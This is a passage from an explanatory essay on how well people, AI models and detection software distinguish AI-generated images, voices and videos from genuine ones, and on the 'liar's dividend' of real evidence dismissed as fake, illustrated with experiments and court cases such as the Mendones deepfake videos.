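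Excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure", people were right 64.8% of the time. They accepted 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the authentic photographs. They caught 93.0% of the fakes from the weakest generator, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and 51.0% of those from Black Forest Labs' Flux 2 Max, the two strongest. Developers have since released better generators.

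The researchers call those last two results indistinguishable from chance, which is slightly too harsh. People who guess flag fake and authentic pictures equally often, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. These participants flagged 48.5% of the fakes from the hardest generator and 35.8% of the authentic photographs, a ratio of about 1.35. If half the pictures are fake, one that a participant flags has about a 58% chance of being fake, which is too weak a basis for firing someone.

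Receipts are the images in the collection most like Pike's screenshot. People caught 71% of the fake receipts, somewhat more than their average, but they also rejected 51% of the real ones. The higher catch rate came more from suspicion of all receipts than from skill at telling real from fake. With pictures of broken electronics, people leaned toward the opposite mistake, missing 43% of the fakes and rejecting 31% of the real ones.

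The team gave the same pictures to four general-purpose AI models that can analyse images: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. None of them flagged an authentic photograph as fake, but on average they caught only 44.1% of the fakes, and only 5.9% of those from the generator whose images were hardest to detect.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the director uploads one of Pike's photographs to such a model, and the model classifies it as real. Given 100 authentic photographs and 100 fakes from the hardest generator, the model would pass all the authentic ones and about 94 of the fakes. Of the 194 pictures that pass, 48.5% would be fake. (People caught the same percentage of these fakes, but that is a coincidence.) The director started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the photograph was fake, so the check has changed almost nothing. A director who started at 20%, as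 in the earlier example, would end at 19%.

The table extends this calculation to other cases in the study, always starting from 50%.

| Check | Source of the fakes | Fakes that pass | Chance of a fake after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI model, on average | Hardest generator | 94.1% | 48.5% |
| One AI model, on average | All six generators | 55.9% | 36% |
| All four AI models | All six generators | 38.8% | 28% |
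| Four models with unrelated errors (hypothetical) | All six generators | 9.9% | 9% |
| One AI model, on average | Easiest generator | 2.4% | 2% |

A pass is less reassuring than it would be if the director knew that Pike had used the generator whose fakes are easiest to detect, and a forger has no reason to choose a weak one.

Asking more models helps less than one might expect, because the four models tended to miss the same fakes. When all four pass a picture, the chance that it is fake falls from 50% to 28%. It would fall to 9% if their mistakes were unrelated. Pike's three photographs of one meeting raise the same problem.

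A flag is much more informative than a pass, though slightly less reliable than the perfect record suggests. With no false alarms on 200 photographs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, and with half the pictures fake, about four in five flagged pictures would be fake even if all the fakes came from the generator whose fakes were hardest to detect. The photographs also came from public collections and web searches, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

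### Confidence and reasons

People in the Montréal study could tell fairly well when they were right. On a confidence scale of 1 to 7, their accuracy rose from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7. Looking longer did not help much. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people took longest over the pictures they couldn't decide on.

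The AI models were wrong more often when they were more confident. Nearly all their answers were at confidence level 6 or 7. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at level 5 and 29% of the time at level 7. The mix of pictures exaggerates this pattern, since the models saw six fakes for every authentic photograph and tended to judge fakes to be real with high confidence. Even so, a model's high confidence that a picture is real should not reassure a director.

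The models' verdicts and confidence ratings together carried more information than the verdicts alone. The researchers combined the two into a suspicion score and checked how often a fake scored higher than an authentic picture. This happened 81% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 69% for people. Lowering the score at which a picture is flagged would therefore catch more fakes, but it would also lead to accusations against some honest photographers.

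The reasons people and models gave help explain their mistakes. When GPT-5.1 accepted a picture as real, 96% of its explanations were stock phrases about natural textures and the absence of visible faults, compared with 14% of people's explanations. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the explanations. People drew on intuition and everyday life instead. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models accepted it with high confidence, but one participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way.

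Looking for oddities also led people to misjudge real receipts. They pointed to creases, warped edges and crooked lines of text as signs of forgery, though all are normal on thermal paper. Telling them to look harder at the text would not have helped, because they were already doing so. A truthful accuser with a crumpled receipt could therefore lose credibility with the most careful readers.

People and models notice different things, so their errors overlap only weakly. One measure of this overlap runs from 0, meaning no relationship between two judges' successes, to 1, meaning they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. People scored 0.26 to 0.34 with each model, while the models scored 0.66 to 0.84 with one another. Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the pictures, and the reverse was true on 10.4%.

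That makes a combination attractive, but both groups were wrong on 15.2% of the pictures, so even someone who always knew which group to believe could be right on only about 85%. The director doesn't know which to believe, so if a colleague finds the photograph suspicious and the software passes it, the disagreement is a reason to look for other evidence.

### Faces

Faces are the most studied kind of fake. The latest meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), pools the results of 36 studies with 13,197 participants. People were right 56.1% of the time, slightly but reliably better than chance, and did better on real faces than on fake ones. Results varied widely between studies.

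An older meta-analysis, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, covered 86,155 participants and all kinds of media and found almost the same overall figure, 55.5%. But each average mixes easy fakes with hard ones, as the Montréal average did, and researchers keep replacing the fakes they test. The similar figures therefore don't show that people have always been roughly this bad at spotting fakes or that better generators have made no difference.

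Newer fakes are sometimes easier to spot. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before training, people judging one picture at a time were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020, but 75 to 82% of the time with pictures made through GPT-5 in 2025. The newer faces had fewer local defects but looked too polished, which untrained people noticed. Fabricated evidence may not be as easy to spot, because a forger would presumably want ordinary, flawed snapshots like those the Montréal team requested from its generators.

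### Cloned voices

Cloned voices seem harder to detect than AI-generated faces. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested the same 172 young adults on both, and they were right about 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices. People who did well on one task did not do noticeably better on the other. Confidence was some guide to accuracy with faces but none with voices, so a director who feels certain about a recording has no more reason to trust that judgement than one who feels unsure.

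The voices belonged to strangers. A colleague who has worked with Halloran for ten years might do better. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, lists familiarity with the person among the things that affect accuracy.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used an online game in which 1,768 players listened to clips and decided whether they were real. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. The fakes may have been easier to catch because many of the 138 systems that produced them were outdated, and because players could replay each clip and learned the answer after every round. Players caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial systems, the kind a forger can most easily use.

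The larger change was in how players judged genuine recordings. They accepted 72.7% of them in 2021 but only 64.1% in 2026, when they wrongly rejected more than a third. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of real speech. That may be right, but the newer game also used different genuine recordings, and Ivory and colleagues mention earlier work in which listeners found real voices less convincing when heard alongside good clones. Some of the drop could therefore come from the clips rather than a change in the public.

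### Video and text

People are best at spotting fakes in video. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers were right 76% of the time. They caught 72% of deepfakes and accepted 79% of real videos, and were equally confident in their judgements of both. Viewers did better still in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), where they outperformed the automated detectors. They were almost never wrong when they flagged a video as fake, but they missed about 29% of the fakes.

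*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared software with large samples of students at spotting fake faces in photographs and videos. On photographs, the software was right 97% of the time and the students 49%. On videos, the students were right 63% of the time and the software 49%, because it flagged 86% of the real videos as fake. The fakes were several years old, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. They do show that a detector's success with one kind of material is a poor guide to its success with another.

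Sound was one weakness of older fake videos. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found that viewers had more trouble detecting the same deepfake when an AI voice replaced a voice actor's. Good voice cloning can thus make a video more convincing even if the picture is no better.

There is less evidence on text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices and found that accuracy varied widely but generally clustered around chance. A blog post by the content-protection firm Ceartas, summarising the older meta-analysis, puts people's accuracy with text at 58%, with 52% of AI-written passages and 66% of human ones correctly recognised.

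A perfect score on that test would not solve the director's problem, because recognising AI prose does not show whether a complaint is true. A truthful cleaner may ask a chatbot to write up a complaint, and a liar may write one unaided. The same is true of pictures, to a lesser extent, since someone may use AI to sharpen an honest photograph.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Developers of detection software often report high accuracy. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) cites systems that reached 98.76% on standard laboratory collections by checking, among other things, whether lip movements matched speech. Accuracy can drop sharply on material outside the collections used for testing.

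The Montréal team also tried three purpose-built image detectors. One caught none of the 1,200 fakes, another 1.2% and the third 9.2%, though all three accepted nearly every authentic photograph. The detector that caught 1.2% is apparently the same as, or closely related to, the one that scored 97% on the older faces in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study. It had learned to recognise traces that newer generators no longer leave.

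*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) measured this drop using deepfakes shared on social media during 2024. It scored detectors by how well they ranked fakes above genuine items, the same measure on which Gemini 3 Flash got 81%. Freely available detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than they had on laboratory sets. None scored above 58% when used as supplied, compared with 50% for guessing.

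Commercial products did better. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* that the best commercial image detector was right 82% of the time on the same material. They also got 81% from a simple free method by choosing its settings more carefully, so part of the gap was due to tuning. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached 90% for any medium.

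The most recent of these tests is the most relevant to accusations, because its fakes had circulated as evidence for some claim or had at least passed as photographs. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social media, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Each detector's score was the average of the share of fakes it caught and the share of genuine photographs it accepted. The purpose-built detector with the best record on other collections fell from 95.0% on those to 60.6% on this one. For 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors were wrong.

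General-purpose AI models did better here than the purpose-built programs, averaging 73.1% against 58.0% for the ten programs that analyse only the image. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real photographs. If it passed an image with a 50% chance of being fake, that chance would fall to 29%, compared with 48.5% in the Montréal example. However, the models relied partly on captions and visible AI labels around the pictures, and did worse when they saw only the picture. They may also have recognised a few fakes that were already famous.

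False alarm rates varied between models. The leader's was low, but another general-purpose model flagged 16.6% of the genuine photographs while catching 61.5% of the fakes. Among 20 forgeries and 80 genuine items, that model would flag about 12 forgeries and 13 genuine items. A director who treated its flags as proof of forgery would therefore wrong a truthful accuser in just over half of the flagged cases.

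Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues describe a Chinese case, reported by Dazhong News, in which someone submitted an edited photograph as proof that a fire hazard was gone. The edit had removed two parked vehicles. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and flagged the edit. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most detectors accepted both versions. An edit of this kind leaves most of a real photograph intact, and it may be enough to support a false accusation.

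These results may still be too optimistic, because the collection included only fakes that somebody had already exposed. As with the Soviet forgeries, nobody can measure how detectors would perform on the ones that escaped notice.

### Training people to look for faults

Some experiments tried to improve people's ability to spot fakes, such as by teaching them what to look for. In Stockner and colleagues' meta-analysis, detection averaged 62.2% in these experiments, compared with 56.1% in all experiments. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* describes the results of such attempts as mixed.

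The best recent evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who made two kinds of lesson. The general lesson was a five-minute video with ten practice questions about faults common to five face generators. The specific lesson was shorter and covered only the generator whose pictures the participant would then see.

| Pictures to judge | Lesson | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | General | 56.5% | 67.6% |
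| StyleGAN2 (2020) | Specific | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | General | 88.0% | 81.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | Specific | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | General | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Specific | 82.0% | 93.9% |

Training people to spot faults can still work, and the effect can last. Among the 342 people who came back five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly. But to use the specific lesson, a viewer has to know which generator made the fake. The director doesn't know what Pike used, or whether Pike used AI at all, and would have to rely on the general lesson. With the two newer generators, that lesson either didn't help or did harm, because people rejected more real faces.

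*What I See is What I Hear* (2026) makes the similar point that warnings can make people more likely to call an authentic clip fake without making them better at recognising deepfakes. A director who has just attended a course on deepfakes could therefore be more likely to dismiss a truthful accuser's clip than one who has not.

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, consider training in specific faults "largely ineffective". They instead taught 45 people to attend to overall impressions of a face, such as how symmetrical, attractive or memorable it was. Everyone improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at around 50% or lower. A second team replicated the result online. Dawel explains in AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that untrained people often take symmetry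 and attractiveness as signs that a face is human, so part of the gain probably came from correcting that mistake.

"Largely ineffective" seems too strong a description of the older approach, given Guo and colleagues' results. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* also found that a short lesson on rendering faults, with feedback, helped both ordinary viewers and people with an exceptional memory for faces. Without the lesson, the exceptional group performed at about chance and the ordinary viewers performed below chance. Dawel and colleagues' own method has worked on StyleGAN faces, but they have not yet established whether it works on other AI-generated faces or how long the benefit lasts.

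The training in these experiments covered only portraits, and cues such as facial symmetry don't help anyone judge a chat log. The training also works only if the forger has left the faults in place, and a forger can take the same training to learn which faults to remove.

### How far the tests resemble an accusation

Most of the differences between these tests and Pike's case make fakes easier to spot in the tests. The Montréal team used the first picture each generator produced, without retouching it, and Guo and colleagues did much the same with their face images. Pike can select and retouch pictures, so the fakes that reach a director should be better than the average fake in an experiment.

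Participants also know that they are looking for fakes. Ivory and colleagues point out that people normally assume what they see and hear is authentic until something makes them suspicious. Their participants leaned towards "real" even after being told that some items were synthetic, and would probably lean further in ordinary life. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) likewise argues that researchers overestimate how well people detect fake voices when they study them without the cues of everyday communication. For example, when a call seems to come from a known colleague, the listener has reasons to trust it that are unrelated to the sound.

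Experiments usually use equal numbers of real and fake items, which matters less for measuring skill than for deciding whether to act on a verdict. Groh and colleagues varied the share of fake speeches and found no significant effect on how well people told fake speeches from real ones. But in an office where forgeries are rare, a flagged item is more likely to be real than it would be in an evenly split experiment.

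The lack of context, by contrast, made the task harder than a real investigation. Montréal's participants could not zoom in, question the person who took the picture or examine the broken object. The director can ask Halloran about the café, look up the bank transfer and request Pike's phone. Low scores in these experiments therefore show how little can be learned from appearance, but they do not measure how well a careful investigation would do.

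None of these experiments tested judges who had an interest in the answer. Participants had no reason to want a dented car to be real. A director who wants Halloran gone may accept a detector's pass as confirmation and dismiss a flag as a software error, while Halloran's friends may do the reverse. Even a correct verdict may not undo the damage, as in the experiment with the fake bribery confession.

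## Studies of real evidence dismissed as fake

If Halloran really did ask for the bribe and Pike has a genuine recording of the call, Halloran can now tell the director that Pike cloned the voice. The director knows that voice clones exist and may already half believe the claim. In Müller and Choong's listening game, players rejected more than a third of genuine recordings as fake, even though no accused person was urging them to.

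### Where the idea comes from

The term "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes*, a paper that law professors Chesney and Citron posted as a draft in July 2018 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2019. They argue that the public gradually learns that software can make convincing fakes of real people. When a guilty person then calls a genuine recording fake, more listeners will think the denial might be true. This dividend therefore "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". Chesney and Citron add that people who already side with the accused get an excuse to ignore evidence they dislike.

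They also describe a riskier tactic, in which the guilty person fabricates evidence that contradicts the accusation. For example, Halloran could generate a second version of the call in which Pike offers the money and Halloran refuses it.

Detail used to be a sign that a recording was genuine, because anyone who called it fake was implying that an enemy had hired an impersonator and a sound editor. Now that a generator can do their work, the same denial is much easier to believe, although nothing about the recording has changed. Pike would not be safer with a bad recording, since Wegmann and colleagues found that visible flaws can make even genuine video less credible.

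The name is a little one-sided, since the same doubt helps an innocent Halloran against a voice that Pike really cloned. Chesney and Citron predicted that guilty people would try this denial and that it would work. News reports can show that guilty people try it, but to find out whether it works, researchers have to compare people who heard the denial with people who did not.

### Five experiments with real scandals

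Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. The experiments used four politicians, two from each party, none of whom still held or sought office. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript.

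The researchers then invented the politician's response. In one version, the politician called the story false and misleading and stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days. In another, the politician blamed opponents for spreading it, which gives supporters a reason to rally. A comparison group saw no response. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Because the incidents were real, every denial was false, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

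The table gives the changes in support in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Politician's response | Compared with | Form of the scandal | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | Silence | Text (four experiments) | +0.17 |
| My opponents are behind this | Silence | Text (four experiments) | +0.21 |
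| It is hard to know what is true | Silence | Video (2021 and 2022) | None detected |
| My opponents are behind this | Silence | Video (2021) | None detected |
| My opponents are behind this | Silence | Video (2022) | +0.14 |
| It is hard to know what is true | Apology | Text (one experiment) | +0.10 |
| Plain denial | Apology | Text (one experiment) | None detected |

Claiming that a written report was fake helped the politician keep support. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw either denial. When the team repeated the experiment in 2022, the share was 58% with no response and about 49% after a denial.

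Not all of these people became supporters. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, the researchers' online supplement, breaks the answers down by party. In the first experiment, among people from the rival party, the neutral share rose from 22% to 34% after the politician appealed to uncertainty, while the share offering support fell from 26% to 21%. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the exact figures mean little. But a shift from hostility to neutrality can be enough for an accused person. Halloran only has to convince the director that the recording is too doubtful to act on, even if the director never concludes that it is fake.

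### Whether mentioning fakery adds anything

Politicians were saying "I never said that" long before anyone worried about fakes, so the third experiment, with 2,996 people, compared three replies to a written report: an appeal to uncertainty, a plain denial and an apology. The appeal to uncertainty won more support than the apology, while support for the plain denial did not differ significantly from either. The difference between the appeal to uncertainty and the plain denial was 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

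If a plain denial works about as well as calling the evidence fake, liars may be getting the same benefit they always have. This is the weakest point in the case for a specifically modern liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge it, and suggest that public worry about misinformation may have made plain denials more effective too. Their experiments can't show which explanation is right, because nobody ran the same test decades ago.

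It is also unclear how the denials worked, because in three of the experiments they had no significant effect on whether people believed the story. In the fifth, the researchers asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words. Belief was 44% when the politician gave no response, 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. Some participants may have liked a politician who fought back, whether or not they believed the denial.

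General trust in the media was no lower after a denial than after silence. This is mildly reassuring, because Chesney and Citron had feared a wider loss of trust. However, only 23 to 33% of the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with, and each participant saw only one or two scandals. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty than after an apology, most likely because an apology confirms that the reporters were right.

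### What a fact-check did

In the second experiment, some participants read the politician's appeal to uncertainty and then a statement, attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, confirming that the politician had made the remarks. The appeal alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations. With the fact-check added, support was 0.012 standard deviations lower than when the politician stayed silent, so the appeal no longer increased support.

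This result is encouraging but fragile. The gain that the fact-check removed was among the smallest in the series and only borderline significant. The fact-checker also had the last word, whereas a real politician would respond. Few people seek out such help, either. At the end of the survey, fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the links about spotting fake news and deepfakes.

The fact-checkers in the experiment could vouch for the remarks because the researchers had chosen incidents that really happened. In a workplace dispute, Halloran's director has nobody to vouch for Pike's recording and would first have to establish that it was genuine.

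### Whether video still resists denial

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to falsely call a real video a deepfake, although people often remember this research as showing that it doesn't. In 2021 neither type of denial helped against video, but in 2022 blaming opponents did, and the gain was statistically indistinguishable from the gain against text. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The later experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling ran high, and recruited people from a different survey website. Awareness had also grown, with the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes falling from 22% in 2021 to 8% in 2022. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, a plain-language account from Brookings, the researchers warn that false claims might become more effective as awareness increases.

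The wording of the denials may also have exaggerated the difference between text and video. The politician only had to say that the story was untrue when responding to a transcript, but responding to a video meant claiming that somebody had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe.

Of the later studies covered here, only a German one used genuine video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that denials had failed against the American clips partly because half of the clips were somewhat familiar to viewers, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. In early 2024 they showed each of 182 people, mostly students, one of two real clips in which an American state politician slurs words during a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk.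 Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake, both invented by the researchers.

| Rating, on a scale from 1 to 7 | After the apology | After the deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| First politician's leadership ability | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Second politician's leadership ability | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Suspicion that the first video was manipulated | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Suspicion that the second video was manipulated | 3.32 | 4.12 |

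The gain in perceived leadership was about one standard deviation, far larger than the effects the American team found. Grohmann and colleagues conclude that falsely calling a real video a deepfake does benefit the person who makes the claim. Like the American team, they found no effect on general trust in the media.

Part of this gain, though, probably arose because apologising lowered the politician's ratings. A slurred speech can have an innocent explanation, such as illness or exhaustion, and a politician who apologises rules it out. The experiment had no group that saw the clip without a response, so it can't show how much the apology lowered ratings and how much the denial raised them. The team's own analysis also suggests this, since only about a sixth of the total effect came through the belief that the video was fake.

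The suspicion ratings are harder to explain away, because a rating of 4 meant "undecided" and viewers of the first clip moved clearly past it after reading the false claim. A false claim about a genuine video can therefore make people more inclined to think the video is fake, at least when they know neither the politician nor the incident.

The older finding probably overstates how well video withstands denial today, though it is unclear by how much. The American clips predate tools that generate realistic video from a typed request. The German experiment also predates today's generators, and it lacked a comparison with silence. Neither study tested audio alone, which is a serious gap because politicians often face leaked audio, and people in the detection experiments had more trouble judging cloned voices than AI-made faces.

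If viewers do still believe real videos despite denials, people who truthfully deny a convincing deepfake may get no benefit either, as Schiff and colleagues point out. Viewers who trust a clip over a guilty politician's word will presumably trust one over an innocent buyer's word too.

### Warnings about AI and belief in true news

One step in Chesney and Citron's argument is that learning about fakes makes people doubt real material. Researchers can test this without a politician's denial. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 897 Canadians in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create a false story, with a realistic picture, in which a court convicts Vladimir Putin of war crimes. A second group learned how the same tools could produce a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes. A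 third saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight headlines with pictures, four real and four AI-made, and said whether each event had occurred.

The group that learned about false news had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than the group with no video. Someone who would otherwise reject half the items would now reject about 54%. Suspicion rose about equally for real and false news, and people became no better at telling them apart. The potato-car group fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either.

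A small rise in suspicion of all news does more harm when most news is true. Suppose 5 of every 100 items a person sees are false (an invented figure). If the person becomes 4 percentage points more likely to reject any item, they will reject, on average, 0.2 more false items and 3.8 more true ones per 100.

The evidence for the rise is weaker than this suggests. Tulin and colleagues counted each person's eight answers as separate observations, which can make a result look more certain than it is. When they calculated a single suspicion score for each person, the groups did not differ significantly. The video also gave no tips on spotting fakes, so it resembled a news report about AI more than a lesson.

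Another of their results fits poorly with the idea that education increases the dividend. People who said they had not been familiar with generative AI had 33% higher odds of calling news fake than people who said they had been. Familiarity may teach people what the tools can't do, or the two groups may have differed in other ways, since the researchers did not choose who was familiar with AI.

### Politicians who called recordings fake

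People were dismissing real evidence as fake before voices could be cloned on a laptop. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts called tapes of derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although Schiff and colleagues report that experts had confirmed them. The same year, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. Such a statement can be true and still mislead, because a few old photos in circulation don't make the others fake.

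AI has given such denials a ready-made explanation. In *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?*, an opinion column about a run of leaked recordings in Zimbabwe, Mbofana (2026) writes that the prominent people implicated blame voice cloning "almost without exception". Defendants have tried similar arguments in court. But even a long list of denials can't show how many were lies, and some of the Zimbabwean recordings may well be clones.

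A truthful denial sounds just like a false one. On 4 December 2026 the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, said that an audio clip circulating online was an AI-generated imitation of her voice, and called its content deeply offensive. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) reports her statement but no forensic finding. Bass may well be right, but a reader who had learned only that politicians lie about deepfakes might wrongly assume she was lying.

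Sometimes people who don't appear in a recording call it fake. In Gabon, opponents of the president alleged that a video showing him in good health was a deepfake. The allegation had not been proven, but according to Schiff and colleagues it helped spur a failed military coup.

### A false denial that failed

A case from Sudan is of a rarer kind because investigators established that the recording was real and a researcher studied how the public took the denial. In the summer of 2023, a few months into Sudan's civil war, somebody leaked a conversation between the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others that included contentious views on the 2018 revolution. Ardol posted a joint statement with one of them, saying that the recording was AI-generated. They argued that samples of their voices were publicly available and that anyone's voice, even a dead person's, was now easy to imitate. Mohamed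 (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, reports that investigations found the recording authentic.

Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies to the statement on X. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason for distrust, making up about 35% of the reasons Mohamed identified, was that the recording was too sophisticated for AI. Commenters pointed to inside jokes and local slang. One said that a satellite navigation device was audible in the background and that two voices overlapped in a way AI could hardly produce at the time.

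So in July 2023 detail could still protect a real recording from being dismissed as fake, at least among these commenters. Part of that protection was temporary, as the commenter who wrote "at that stage" seems to have realised. A better generator can copy overlapping voices and background noise, but a forger has to know the inside jokes to include them.

The replies are limited evidence of the denial's effect, because the most-liked comments are the ones that pleased the crowd, and people who quietly accepted the denial had little reason to comment. There is also no comparison case in which Ardol kept silent. The denial clearly failed to win over the commenters, but it might still have softened opinion a little among other readers, as the false denials did in the American experiments.

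### Whether partisans would have disbelieved anyway

The objection about prior belief applies to denials as well as accusations. People may choose whom to believe out of loyalty, and deepfakes may only give partisans a new argument. Some of Ardol's critics fit this description. Distrust of Ardol made up about 16% of the reasons Mohamed found, and demands that the speakers answer for their words made up another 23%.

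A second case from Sudan supports the objection better. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which the head of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. Among 106 of the most-liked replies, 82.1% distrusted the post, but only about 10% of the reasons concerned AI. About 37% were attacks on the presenter's motives or reputation, and 16% came from people who accepted the recording as real but disputed the presenter's account of it. Most of these people were right to distrust the post, but their reasons would have led them to reject a genuine recording too.

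The objection is much weaker against the American experiments. Schiff and colleagues assigned the politician's responses at random, so fixed loyalty can't explain why one group was more supportive than another. Denials that blamed opponents also raised support in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and 0.17 in the rival party.

Those scandals were embarrassing remarks by people who had left politics, and few participants probably cared much about the outcome. Schiff and colleagues consider it possible that with a sitting president, loyalties would be too strong for any denial to matter, or that supporters would be more eager to believe one.

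The independents are probably the best guide to Halloran's case, because a director need not be on anyone's side. Both kinds of denial also raised support among independents, but they had only read about the scandal, whereas Halloran's director can play the recording.

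## Cases from courts and police investigations

Unlike a hospital director, courts and police can question people under oath, search phones and make a bank open its records. Since 2025 they have used these powers to expose several AI forgeries, but sometimes only after the forgery had kept a suspect out of jail or put an innocent person on trial.

### The Mendones videos

Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, sued the property company Cushman & Wakefield in California. In March 2025 they asked for a ruling without a trial and filed videos in which a witness named Geri Haas appeared to give testimony. They had also filed a video that seemed to show the real Haas, so Judge Victoria Kolakowski could compare it with the others.

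The legal commentator Berman quotes Kolakowski's order at length. In two of the videos, the supposed Haas had a different accent, rhythm and manner from the real Haas and spoke in a monotone. The lips did not match the words, and the footage looped. Kolakowski listed nine suspect exhibits. She found that two were deepfakes and three more were AI-made or altered. She remained suspicious of the other four but lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

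| Where the fault was | What Kolakowski noticed | What a better generator would change |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of Haas | Flat speech, mismatched lips, looping footage | Nearly all of it |
| Videos of Haas | Accent and gestures unlike the real Haas's | Much of it, if the forger supplied real footage to copy |
| Doorbell-camera photograph | A man in colour against a black-and-white background | All of it |
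| Group chats | Odd fonts and spacing | Most of it |
| Group chats | The same menu bar in both, although the plaintiffs said they came from different apps | Nothing, unless the forger noticed |
| File metadata | Unusual entries, such as a copyright claim | Nothing, unless the forger also edited the metadata |
| Maridol Mendones's remarks in court | Some of the witnesses were dead or she could not reach them | Nothing |

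The remarks in the last row, made at a hearing in June, strengthened Kolakowski's suspicion. She then ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits under oath. Maridol Mendones declared that the videos of Haas did involve AI, but that Haas had supplied them that way. According to the metadata, however, one of the videos came from the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's own AI features. Kolakowski found the explanation not credible.

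This is probably the weakest step in her reasoning. Haas could have used an AI service on another device, and Kolakowski suspected that somebody had tampered with metadata. The camera entry is still a problem for the plaintiffs, because if software generated the whole video, no phone camera filmed it and the entry was false.

Berman compares this with *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center*, an American case from 2021 that is closer to Pike's chat log. The plaintiff's evidence included a harassing text message supposedly displayed on an iPhone 5. A forensic expert for the defence showed that the phone's operating system could not have displayed one of the message's emoji. An image generator can draw any emoji a forger asks for, but the forger has to know which version the phone would have displayed.

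eDiscovery Today, a site about electronic evidence, reports that Kolakowski dismissed the case on 9 September 2025, after the plaintiffs failed to appear at the final hearing. She had considered excluding only the proven fakes, but feared that others "might sneak through". She also decided against referring the plaintiffs for criminal prosecution, which she called "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial".

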